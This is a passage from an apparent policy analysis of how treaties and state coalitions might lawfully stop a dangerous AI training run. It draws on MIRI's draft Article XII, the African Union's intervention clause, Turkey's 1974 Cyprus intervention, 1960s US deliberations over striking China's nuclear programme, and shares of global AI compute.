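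Proportionality needs more adjustment. If the coalition compares the damage from its attack with the deaths of everyone on Earth, the criterion no longer limits anything. It makes more sense to compare the attack with other ways of stopping the same run. For example, if cutting the data centre's power would work, the coalition should not destroy the building. It also should not attack the country's other data centres just because they might be dangerous one day.

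Mixed motives do not automatically rule out an intervention, since the commission required only that preventing suffering be the main purpose. But a government that bombs a foreign data centre while its own companies train larger models will have trouble convincing others that this is its main purpose. It could pause comparable runs at home before the attack, let outside inspectors confirm the pause, and promise not to use any model or research it captured. These steps would give up some commercial or military advantage, so they would be better evidence of its intentions than public statements. The commission also looked for support from the people an intervention was meant to help. An AI coalition would claim to be protecting all of humanity, which has no obvious way to give or refuse its support.

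The commission recognised that the requirement of reasonable prospects would probably rule out military action against any of the permanent members, even if a coalition met all the other criteria. A war between major powers could kill far more people than the intervention saved. Attacking a nuclear-armed state creates an immediate risk of war in order to reduce a disputed risk from AI. Some supporters of a training limit might reply that extinction would be worse than even a nuclear war, but the comparison also depends on how likely each outcome is.

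Even a successful intervention against an AI programme might be difficult to defend afterwards. In Kosovo, the return of refugees helped NATO to argue that it had been right to act. If a coalition destroyed a data centre and no AI catastrophe followed, its supporters would say the attack had prevented one, while the target would say there had never been any danger. The coalition might find evidence in captured test results or the developer's internal warnings, but bombing the site could destroy this evidence.

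## Treaty clauses that authorise action in advance

A coalition would be in a much stronger legal position if the state with the dangerous programme had already agreed that others could stop it. When states join a treaty, each can accept a clause that lets the others take certain measures if it breaks the rules. The others then don't need the Security Council's permission, so a later veto cannot stop them. The Council could still order them not to use the clause, and its order would override the treaty because Article 103 of the UN Charter puts Charter obligations above other treaties. But any permanent member in the coalition could veto that order.

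Under the 2001 Articles on state responsibility, if a state validly consents to an act that would otherwise be unlawful, the act is lawful towards that state as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. A government might well agree to inspections but not to air strikes, so a treaty should let states consent to each kind of action separately.

| What the state accepts | Can it still resist? | Legal doubt |
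|---|---|---|
| Inspection of suspected sites | Yes, by keeping inspectors out | Little |
| Loss of chips and rented computing power | No, but it can use the chips it has | Little, if the clause overrides trade agreements between the parties |
| Disablement of its hardware | Only by removing the controls or replacing the chips | Little while it remains a party |
| Armed force | Yes, with its own forces | Serious |

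Disablement is the least familiar of these. The notes to both MIRI drafts suggest chips that need regular approval from several parties, and "killswitches" with which the United States and China could permanently shut down each other's data centres. They also suggest building important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the treaty. These arrangements would be harder to escape than a written promise, but a killswitch would be a tempting weapon in a war or trade dispute, and nobody could reverse a mistake. Withholding approval from chips is safer because the parties can restore it.

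### Article XII of the draft treaty

States that join the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would also consent to the use of force. Article XII authorises "protective actions", which are coercive steps to prevent the development or deployment of superintelligence.

A party may act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or "imminently intends" to do so. The example run would qualify because the draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits has this aim. "Credible evidence" is a low standard of proof. The agency needs "credible information" to carry out a challenge inspection, so much the same evidence could justify an inspection or a bombing.

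The state that wants to act also judges the evidence. The Executive Council can recommend protective action after it finds a violation, but Article XII lets any party act without a vote. The draft's notes express the hope that the council will work fast enough for parties to wait, and add that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. That may be true, but a treaty could at least limit its authorisation to states that wait for the council.

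The draft says protective action should be a last resort, after steps such as trade restrictions, sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A party has to appeal to the Council but does not need its approval, so a veto would not prevent protective action. A party can also skip the milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a 29-day training run would nearly always be time-sensitive.

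The permitted measures include cyber sabotage, military strikes on AI hardware, seizing chip clusters and disabling particular facilities. The acting state must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter, since it prohibits attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians even if the mission requires them. The draft also forbids using protective action as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory or resources.

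The acting state must publish a statement when it begins the action, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's protective purpose, identify the activities and assets it targets, set the conditions for stopping and promise to stop once they are met. This would be better than secret sabotage, because the target would know how to end the attack and other governments could compare the attack with its stated purpose. The action must end when the agency certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed.

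The parties promise not to treat "measured" protective actions as provocations, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action meeting the requirements is neither aggression nor a justification for using force. Read literally, the clause would require a party to let others bomb its data centre without fighting back. Few governments would keep such a promise, and a government under attack could always argue that the action did not meet the requirements.

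Afterwards the Executive Council reviews the action and reports to the conference of all parties. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose restrictions on the state responsible or call for sanctions against it. The draft does not provide for compensation, so the owner of a data centre destroyed by mistake would have to seek it elsewhere.

The draft cites several precedents for protective action, including Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but the attackers did not rely on the target's consent in any of them.

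### The version led by the United States and China

The clause by Scher and colleagues is almost identical and also lets a single party act without a vote. The main difference is in the review. The council of the United States and China, where each has a veto, does not have to report to a conference of all parties.

If the United States or China bombed a data centre in another country, it could therefore veto a finding that the attack was unjustified. Under the book's version, eight votes out of fifteen would be enough to condemn either of them. Other parties would be in the weakest position under the version by Scher and colleagues, because they would have consented to being attacked without having a vote on whether an attack was justified.

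Both versions are also meant to authorise action against states that have not joined. Those states have not consented to the treaty, and the parties cannot expand their own right of self-defence by agreeing among themselves that it covers pre-emptive action. The clause could still affect how other parties react. For example, an ally of the target that had joined the treaty would have promised not to impose sanctions on the attacker. That promise may also be invalid, because states must not recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm.

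### Whether a state can consent to a future attack

*International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus* (Kareklas, 2022) sets out the arguments for and against treaty clauses that authorise action in advance. Supporters say that making binding promises is part of sovereignty, and that an act does not wrong a state that has consented to it. In 1963 the British lawyer Ian Brownlie wrote that a treaty could still give another state a right to intervene by force. One of his examples was a 1903 treaty in which Cuba agreed that the United States could intervene to preserve Cuba's independence and maintain an adequate government. The United States sent troops in 1906 and gave up the right in 1934.

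Opponents rely on Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time it is concluded. The International Law Commission called the UN Charter's ban on force a "conspicuous example" of such a norm. Opponents also cite Article 103 of the Charter, under which the Charter's duty not to use force prevails over a treaty that permits it. Kareklas concludes that even an express treaty right would not make unilateral military intervention lawful.

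The UN Charter's ban on force cannot cover every use of force on foreign soil, because governments often invite foreign troops. France sent forces to Mali in 2013 at the Malian government's request, and hardly anyone called this a breach of the Charter. It is harder to say whether consent given years earlier still counts when the government now objects.

The Institut de Droit International's *Military assistance on request* (2011) suggests that consent given in advance by treaty is not enough. It says that a state must make a fresh request in each case, even if a treaty already provides for military assistance, and that the state can withdraw its consent at any time. The institute is an association of international lawyers, and its resolutions are influential but not binding. This one deals with helping a government against rioters, terrorists and other private actors, but if a government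 can withdraw its consent to receiving help, it can presumably also withdraw its consent to being attacked.

The resolution would fit an AI case in which the government itself wanted to stop the run. If a company seized control of a data centre and the government asked for foreign help to retake it, both the treaty and the fresh request would support the operation.

A clause authorising force could also endanger the rest of the treaty. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it is void as a whole, including its inspection rules. A court would probably try to interpret the clause narrowly to avoid this result, but a state that wanted to escape the treaty's limits on training would have a strong argument that the treaty was void. Drafters could reduce the risk by putting the clause in a separate treaty. The book's draft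 is already expected to be divided among several treaties, according to its notes.

### The African Union's right to intervene

The best-known modern clause authorising intervention in advance is Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000. It gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state makes the decision by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, which is 37 of the 55 members.

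Lawyers disagree about how much this adds to existing law. According to Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities*, the central question is whether Article 4(h) creates a new exception to the ban on force. Defenders of the article say it does not need to, because the members have consented. Amvane argues that in some circumstances the Union could intervene without the prior Security Council authorisation that regional organisations normally need. A later protocol would extend the right to intervene to serious threats to legitimate order, but Svicevic notes that it has not entered into force.

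The Union came close to using the clause in Burundi. In December 2015, after months of political violence, its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 and said it would ask the Assembly to invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused to accept the troops. President Pierre Nkurunziza threatened to fight them, and the following month the Assembly decided not to send them without his agreement. No Security Council veto was involved. The other governments were unwilling to fight their way into a member state, and a coalition might be just as reluctant to attack a well-defended data centre.

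Article 4(h) is still a better model than Article XII in that it covers only members and requires a collective decision before anyone acts. Its triggers would be harder to copy, because they were already international crimes, whereas exceeding a training limit would be an offence only under the new treaty.

### Turkey's intervention in Cyprus

The Cyprus Treaty of Guarantee is closer to Article XII because it let one state act alone. Cyprus signed it in 1960 with Britain, Greece and Turkey as guarantors. If anyone violated the treaty, the guarantors had to consult one another. If they could not act together, each could "take action" with "the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created.

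The text does not say whether this included military action. Kareklas cites an account, based on interviews with Greek negotiators, in which Turkey wanted the word "military" in the treaty and Greece objected that the Charter forbade it. The two sides left the word out, and each kept its own interpretation.

On 15 July 1974 the military government in Athens organised a coup against the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios. The Turkish prime minister, Bulent Ecevit, flew to London two days later, but Britain would not act with him. Turkey invaded on 20 July and cited the treaty.

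Reactions were mixed at first. The Security Council demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention, but the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accepted that Turkey was exercising a treaty right. A British parliamentary committee later concluded that Britain had also had a legal right to intervene. In August, after the coup had collapsed, Turkey launched a second offensive and took more than a third of the island, where its troops remain. This did not restore the arrangements of 1960, and Turkey lost much of the sympathy it had received in July.

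Article XII avoids the ambiguity by mentioning military action explicitly. But like the Cyprus treaty, it limits the purpose of an intervention and leaves the intervening state to interpret that limit, which is a more serious weakness. A promise not to occupy territory therefore offers little protection once foreign troops have arrived.

Cyprus had also complained in the 1960s that other countries had imposed the treaty on it. A legal opinion published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that unequal bargaining power is not coercion. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state agreed to it because of an unlawful threat of force, but not if it agreed because of economic pressure. Scher and colleagues suggest that sanctions could help bring reluctant states into their agreement, and this pressure would probably not invalidate those states' consent. Article XII's threat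 of military action against states outside the agreement is riskier, because a government that joined to avoid being bombed could later argue that its consent was never valid.

### Withdrawing consent and leaving the treaty

A government cannot lawfully cancel its consent to inspections or hardware controls while it remains a party to the treaty. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms or with the agreement of all the other parties. If a government turned inspectors away before leaving, it would breach the treaty and the other parties could take countermeasures. But if it withdrew its consent to the use of force, the UN Charter's ban on force would protect it again.

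Both MIRI versions say that protective action remains available against a state that has left the treaty. They cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea for its 2006 nuclear test, three years after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is a poor precedent, because a coalition blocked by a veto does not have the Council's powers.

A state that leaves a treaty is still responsible for earlier breaches, so the other parties could demand a remedy for an illegal training run it carried out before it left. A treaty can also keep some duties in force after a state withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after withdrawal. An AI treaty could keep inspections and hardware controls in place for any chips a state had obtained as a member. This seems fair, because the state would have received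 those chips partly in return for accepting the controls.

A state might also try to leave the treaty immediately by claiming that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke suggests that one likely case is a non-member country gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. The Vienna Convention allows this argument only if the parties did not foresee the change, so the drafters could weaken the argument by naming that risk in the treaty and stating what should happen if it arises.

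### A clause for the example run

Suppose the example run takes place in a state that is party to a treaty, and that the state's chips need regular approval from the other parties. The treaty has a fifteen-member council in which no member has a veto, and a technical body that monitors data centres. The following clause, invented for this example, takes effect when the technical body reports reasonable grounds to believe that an unlicensed run is under way.

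| Time after the report | What happens | Decision required |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | The state pauses the run and admits inspectors | None |
| By day 3 | The council votes on whether there is a breach | Ten votes, with the accused state excluded |
| Immediately after a vote that finds a breach | Other parties stop supplying chips and rented computing power | None |
| Day 5 | They withhold approval from the chips in that cluster, unless the state has complied | None |
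| Day 90 | All measures end unless the council renews them | Eight votes to renew |

The technical body starts the process so that a rival cannot stop a run merely by complaining. If the body made a mistake and the council found no breach on day 3, the developer would still have lost up to 7.2 million chip-hours, worth about $14 million at $2 an hour. The treaty's members should repay this loss from their common budget, which would make governments more willing to accept an automatic pause.

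The decision would need ten votes, more than the eight the book's draft requires for an inspection, because disabling a cluster does more harm than inspecting it. No state could block the decision alone, but if the accused state had a seat, five of the other fourteen members could block it together. Once the council had found a breach, the next steps would follow without another vote, so the accused state's allies would have only one chance to obstruct them.

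The deadlines are short enough to stop a training run before it finishes. If the technical body reported on day 10 of the run, a state that obeyed would pause by day 11, while one that refused would lose the use of its cluster on day 15, with almost half the run unfinished. The refusing state might still have a copy of the partly trained model, so compliance should include letting inspectors seal the saved copies.

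The cut in supplies comes two days before disablement to give the government a last chance to comply. The clause affects only the cluster named in the report, which reduces harm to ordinary users of the country's other data centres. If inspectors confirm that the state has complied, the measures end early. Otherwise the 90-day limit requires the council to look at the evidence again, which prevents an emergency measure from becoming a permanent embargo without review. Renewal takes fewer votes because ten members have already found a breach.

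A state's consent to these measures should last throughout the notice period for withdrawal, and afterwards for as long as the state keeps chips it obtained under the treaty. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is relatively short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that researchers compared. But if the controls ended when the state gave notice, the example cluster could still complete four runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time.

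The clause does not authorise force, so that the treaty's inspections and hardware controls do not depend on a doubtful right to attack. A determined state could still remove the locks, accept the sanctions and continue its programme, as supporters of Article XII might object. The parties would, however, keep whatever right of self-defence they already had.

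## When the programme belongs to a permanent member

If the example run takes place in a permanent member of the Security Council, that state can veto any order to stop it and can answer an attack with nuclear weapons. It may also supply the coalition's members with chips, cloud services or military protection, which it can withdraw to punish them.

The veto protects a permanent member even after it loses in court. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins a case at the International Court of Justice can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua tried this in 1986, after the court ruled that the United States had unlawfully supported rebels there and laid mines in Nicaraguan waters. The United States vetoed the resolution.

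Striking even one data centre in a permanent member's territory would risk nuclear war, because the approaching aircraft could look like the start of a larger attack. The coalition would therefore have to rely mainly on economic pressure. Western governments have put heavy sanctions on Russia, but the United States would be a much harder target because many countries depend on its chips and cloud services.

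### Shares of the world's AI computing capacity

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else, including Britain, France and Russia.

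| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity delivered since 2022 (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Performance of known GPU clusters (Epoch AI, May 2025) | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Assumed shares in 2031 (Europe 2031) | About 69% | 15% | About 16% |

The two Epoch estimates use different methods, so they do not show that China's share has fallen. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. The shares for 2031 come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which puts Europe's share at only 5 per cent.

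American control extends to AI chips in other countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of that capacity is abroad, but the companies still have to obey American law. A coalition acting against the United States might therefore be renting its own computing power from companies that the United States can regulate.

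China's smaller share is still large in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total. That total would be about 2 million, enough for 20 clusters the size of the one in the example. Better algorithms will make these chips more useful. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After a year, the example cluster could match the result of its 29-day run in between half a day and ten days.

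### American plans to strike China's nuclear programme

The nearest precedent for attacking such a programme is the attack on China's nuclear programme that the United States considered before China's first test, but rejected. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified documents to describe the debate among American officials.

In January 1963, President John F. Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of a nuclear test ban was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. He hoped the Soviet Union would help. W. Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, wrote to him that the two powers could together force China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

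The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed forces, sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of options that April, ranging from diplomatic campaigns through sabotage, blockade and air strikes to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The Joint Chiefs thought open force was unrealistic and warned that China might retaliate if the United States acted alone. They thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated with the United States.

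Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject in May with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin would not discuss China and instead complained about an American plan to include West Germany and other NATO allies in a shared nuclear missile force. Kennedy considered dropping the plan to win Soviet help, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it.

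In July, Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev played down the danger and would not isolate China while France was also refusing to join the ban.

American officials then studied acting without the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack in December 1963, but it required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack. The CIA and Taiwan's government discussed dropping commandos. Kennedy doubted that planes could carry 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without China shooting them down.

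In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished a study of the options. He accepted that destroying the sites would remove an immediate reason for India, and possibly Japan, to build a bomb, but he gave several reasons against an attack:

- American intelligence might not have found all the important sites.
- An attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences.
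- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
- An unprovoked attack would do serious damage to America's standing abroad.

He had also concluded that a nuclear-armed China would remain cautious because the United States was so much stronger. The threat therefore did not justify such large risks.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China's first nuclear test go ahead rather than attack alone without provocation. He was weeks away from an election and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam, which probably made the decision easier. He also agreed to approach Moscow again. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. China tested its bomb on 16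 October.

The test revealed a serious intelligence error. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb made with material from a reactor at Baotou. The bomb tested used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they had believed was behind schedule, so even a fully successful raid on Baotou would not have cut off the bomb's material.

Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. They have a strong case, since China did not use its bomb to attack its neighbours. But Robert Johnson's argument depended on China's leaders being cautious, and cautious leaders could still lose control of an AI model they did not understand.

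China was also a much easier target than it would be now. It had no nuclear weapons, and the government in Taiwan held China's seat at the UN until 1971, so Beijing had no veto. The United States did not depend on Chinese goods either. A coalition considering a strike on a permanent member's data centre today would face most of the same objections, plus the risk of nuclear retaliation.

### A US-China agreement enforced on others

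The United States and China together have about 82 per cent of AI computing capacity, so if they agreed on a limit, they could put enormous pressure on everyone else. MIRI argues that if they and their close allies formed a coalition, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI chips. The coalition could offer members supervised access to its computers for useful work, and ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. This might be enough to stop a run in Britain, France or Russia, whose nuclear weapons would make force too dangerous.

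Rivals have cooperated in this way before. A few years after Khrushchev rebuffed Harriman, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty together and pressed their allies to accept it.

The United States or China would have the most to gain from cheating. If one of them broke the limit, the other could respond by leaving the agreement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 ended this way. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. With AI, responding in kind would mean training larger models, which would add to the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

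The two governments would probably enforce the rule against each other as long as inspections worked, because each would fear being overtaken. Military data centres could make this difficult. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let inspectors into them, and that rivals might then suspect hidden chips even if there were none. He suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their AI chips and let rivals' inspectors check them, but this would also stop the useful services the chips run.

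Two governments with vetoes can relax the limit for themselves and keep it for everyone else. A slower, more open arrangement might reduce this risk. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a deal among all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The plan would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year, and would include companies in several countries.

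### One power and its allies against the other

The United States could instead lead a coalition against a Chinese programme. Its allies produce much of the equipment and memory that China needs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. It also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. The coalition would therefore have considerable power over future Chinese clusters, but very little over a run that uses chips China already has.

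Suppliers that lose Chinese customers would be tempted to leave the coalition, and China could encourage them by threatening to withhold rare earths. But the United States might well defect first. It has already licensed sales of powerful chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, and its partners could reasonably ask why they should give up sales that it allows its own companies.

A coalition formed to help the United States win its AI contest with China is the least likely to apply its rule to its own members, because it has little reason to stop American training runs. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to help the United States while taking advantage of its need for them in that contest. This may be good advice for a country that expects the United States to build superintelligence first and wants a share of the benefits. But China would see the coalition's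 rule as an attempt to hold China back rather than as a safety measure, and the two powers would be left threatening to sabotage each other's data centres.

A Chinese-led coalition against an American programme would have less to withhold. It could cut off rare earths and access to the Chinese market, but the United States and its allies would still control most of the supply of advanced chips.

### Middle powers without the United States or China

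*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the term "middle power" has no settled definition. Here it roughly means countries that are well behind the two leaders in AI but still have economic or technical influence.

A detailed 2025 plan would let such countries begin without the United States or China. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. They would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. All members would impose the penalty at the same time, so that the target could not easily single one out for retaliation. If the coalition grew large enough, the United States or China might join to isolate the other.

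The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union and India together would just about meet both conditions. France's membership would be especially useful because France could veto any Security Council order to lift the sanctions. But a single EU government could block new sanctions, and India would have to give up a good deal of trade and technology.

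The coalition's best leverage would be the chip supply chain. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan joined, it could withhold chipmaking machines, advanced manufacturing and most high-bandwidth memory. Both leading AI powers would suffer, but the United States could retaliate severely. It could restrict cloud services and block exports of the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego and needs for its machines. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on American military protection. If the coalition embargoed the United States, these three would probably leave first, depriving the coalition of much of its influence.

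Under the plan, members would also treat extremely dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right of self-defence. As with Article XII, their agreement could not create that right against a state that had not joined. A group of mostly non-nuclear states also seems very unlikely to bomb the United States or China.

Middle powers could apply the rule to themselves more easily than either leader, because few of them have a frontier programme to give up. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that they pool their resources to build advanced AI, in a project modelled on the research organisation CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. This would make them less dependent on American companies, but it would also give them a programme of their own to protect.

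### When a member gains by leaving

All three coalitions depend on members continuing to think that restraint is worthwhile. Let G be what a member gains by leaving, B the penalties it would face plus the benefits it would lose, and R the cost to that member of the extra danger its departure creates. If it considers only its own interests, it leaves when

G > B + R.

The figures below are invented and in billions of dollars. For the leading AI power, R is the added chance of a disaster that would cost it $10 trillion.

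| Member | G | B | R | Net gain from leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small country with few chips | 5 | 15 | 0 | −10 | Stays |
| Chip supplier with a large customer outside | 60 | 40 | 10 | 10 | Leaves |
| Leading AI power that sees a 1% added risk | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Leaves |
| The same power, if its rival would follow at once | 150 | 100 | 100 | −50 | Stays |
| The same power, if it sees a 4% added risk | 300 | 100 | 400 | −200 | Stays |
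| The same power, after its rival has already left | 400 | 50 | 50 | 300 | Leaves |

The supplier leaves for a fairly small gain, so the coalition could keep it by paying another $10 billion or more. Paying a leading AI power enough to stay would be much harder. Leaving would be less advantageous if a rival could respond quickly, so inspections are valuable even if no court or council can punish what they find. But once one power has left, the other has more to lose by staying, and its own departure adds less danger.

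*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption that a moratorium on superintelligence must be against a state's interests. In the table, as in the earlier sanctions example, a higher estimate of the risk is enough to change the result. However, the government with the lowest estimate is the most likely to leave.

MIRI expects small countries to hesitate to join because monitoring costs more relative to their economies, and suggests that wealthier members help to pay. Without that help, many might prefer to stay outside and benefit from the restraint of others.

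### Selective enforcement and shared danger

Critics could fairly call any of these arrangements rule by the strong. Nuclear enforcement has been selective. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, exempted India from an important restriction at the United States' urging, although India had built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran belongs to the treaty and has no known nuclear weapon, but the United States and Israel have bombed it twice.

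American officials recognised the problem in 1964. Robert Johnson thought other countries might accept action against China if it openly defied worldwide arms control treaties, but France would have had to accept those treaties too. After China's test, a committee led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, considered a much more even-handed policy that combined possible force against China with a blockade of France's Pacific test sites and new limits on America's own nuclear forces. The committee rejected this policy, which would have required the United States to confront an ally and restrict itself.

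Ryan objects that plans for a coalition of democracies give developing countries almost no part in writing the rules. Many of these countries have weak health systems and poor cyber defences, so a biological attack or an AI-assisted hack could hurt them badly. He wants the most exposed states to help set the standards for testing AI. This would make the rules fairer but would not give those states power to enforce them against the United States or China.

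A supporter of selective enforcement could answer that an uncontrollable model would threaten everyone, whoever trained it, so stopping some dangerous training runs is better than stopping none, even if the enforcers are hypocrites. This is a good argument for a country that would otherwise have no protection, but its strength depends on which runs the coalition stops.

Suppose, very crudely, that each country's contribution to the danger is proportional to its computing capacity. If the United States and China enforced a limit only on others, they would address at most 18 per cent of the danger. An American-led coalition that acted only against China would address about 10 per cent. The middle powers would be trying to reduce the other 82 per cent, which comes from the United States and China, but they have the least power to do so.

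Selective enforcement may also create new dangers. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. A government that expects the rules to apply only to its enemies has an especially strong reason to do so. But a leading power that no longer feared a competitor might feel able to slow down, though it might just as easily use the time to extend its lead.

It therefore matters a great deal whether the enforcers accept the limit themselves. If the United States and China kept their own training runs below 10^24 FLOP and let each other's inspectors confirm it, the limit would cover the countries with most of the world's AI computing capacity. A smaller country could still complain of unequal punishment, since it would face an embargo for a breach that would bring Washington only a protest.
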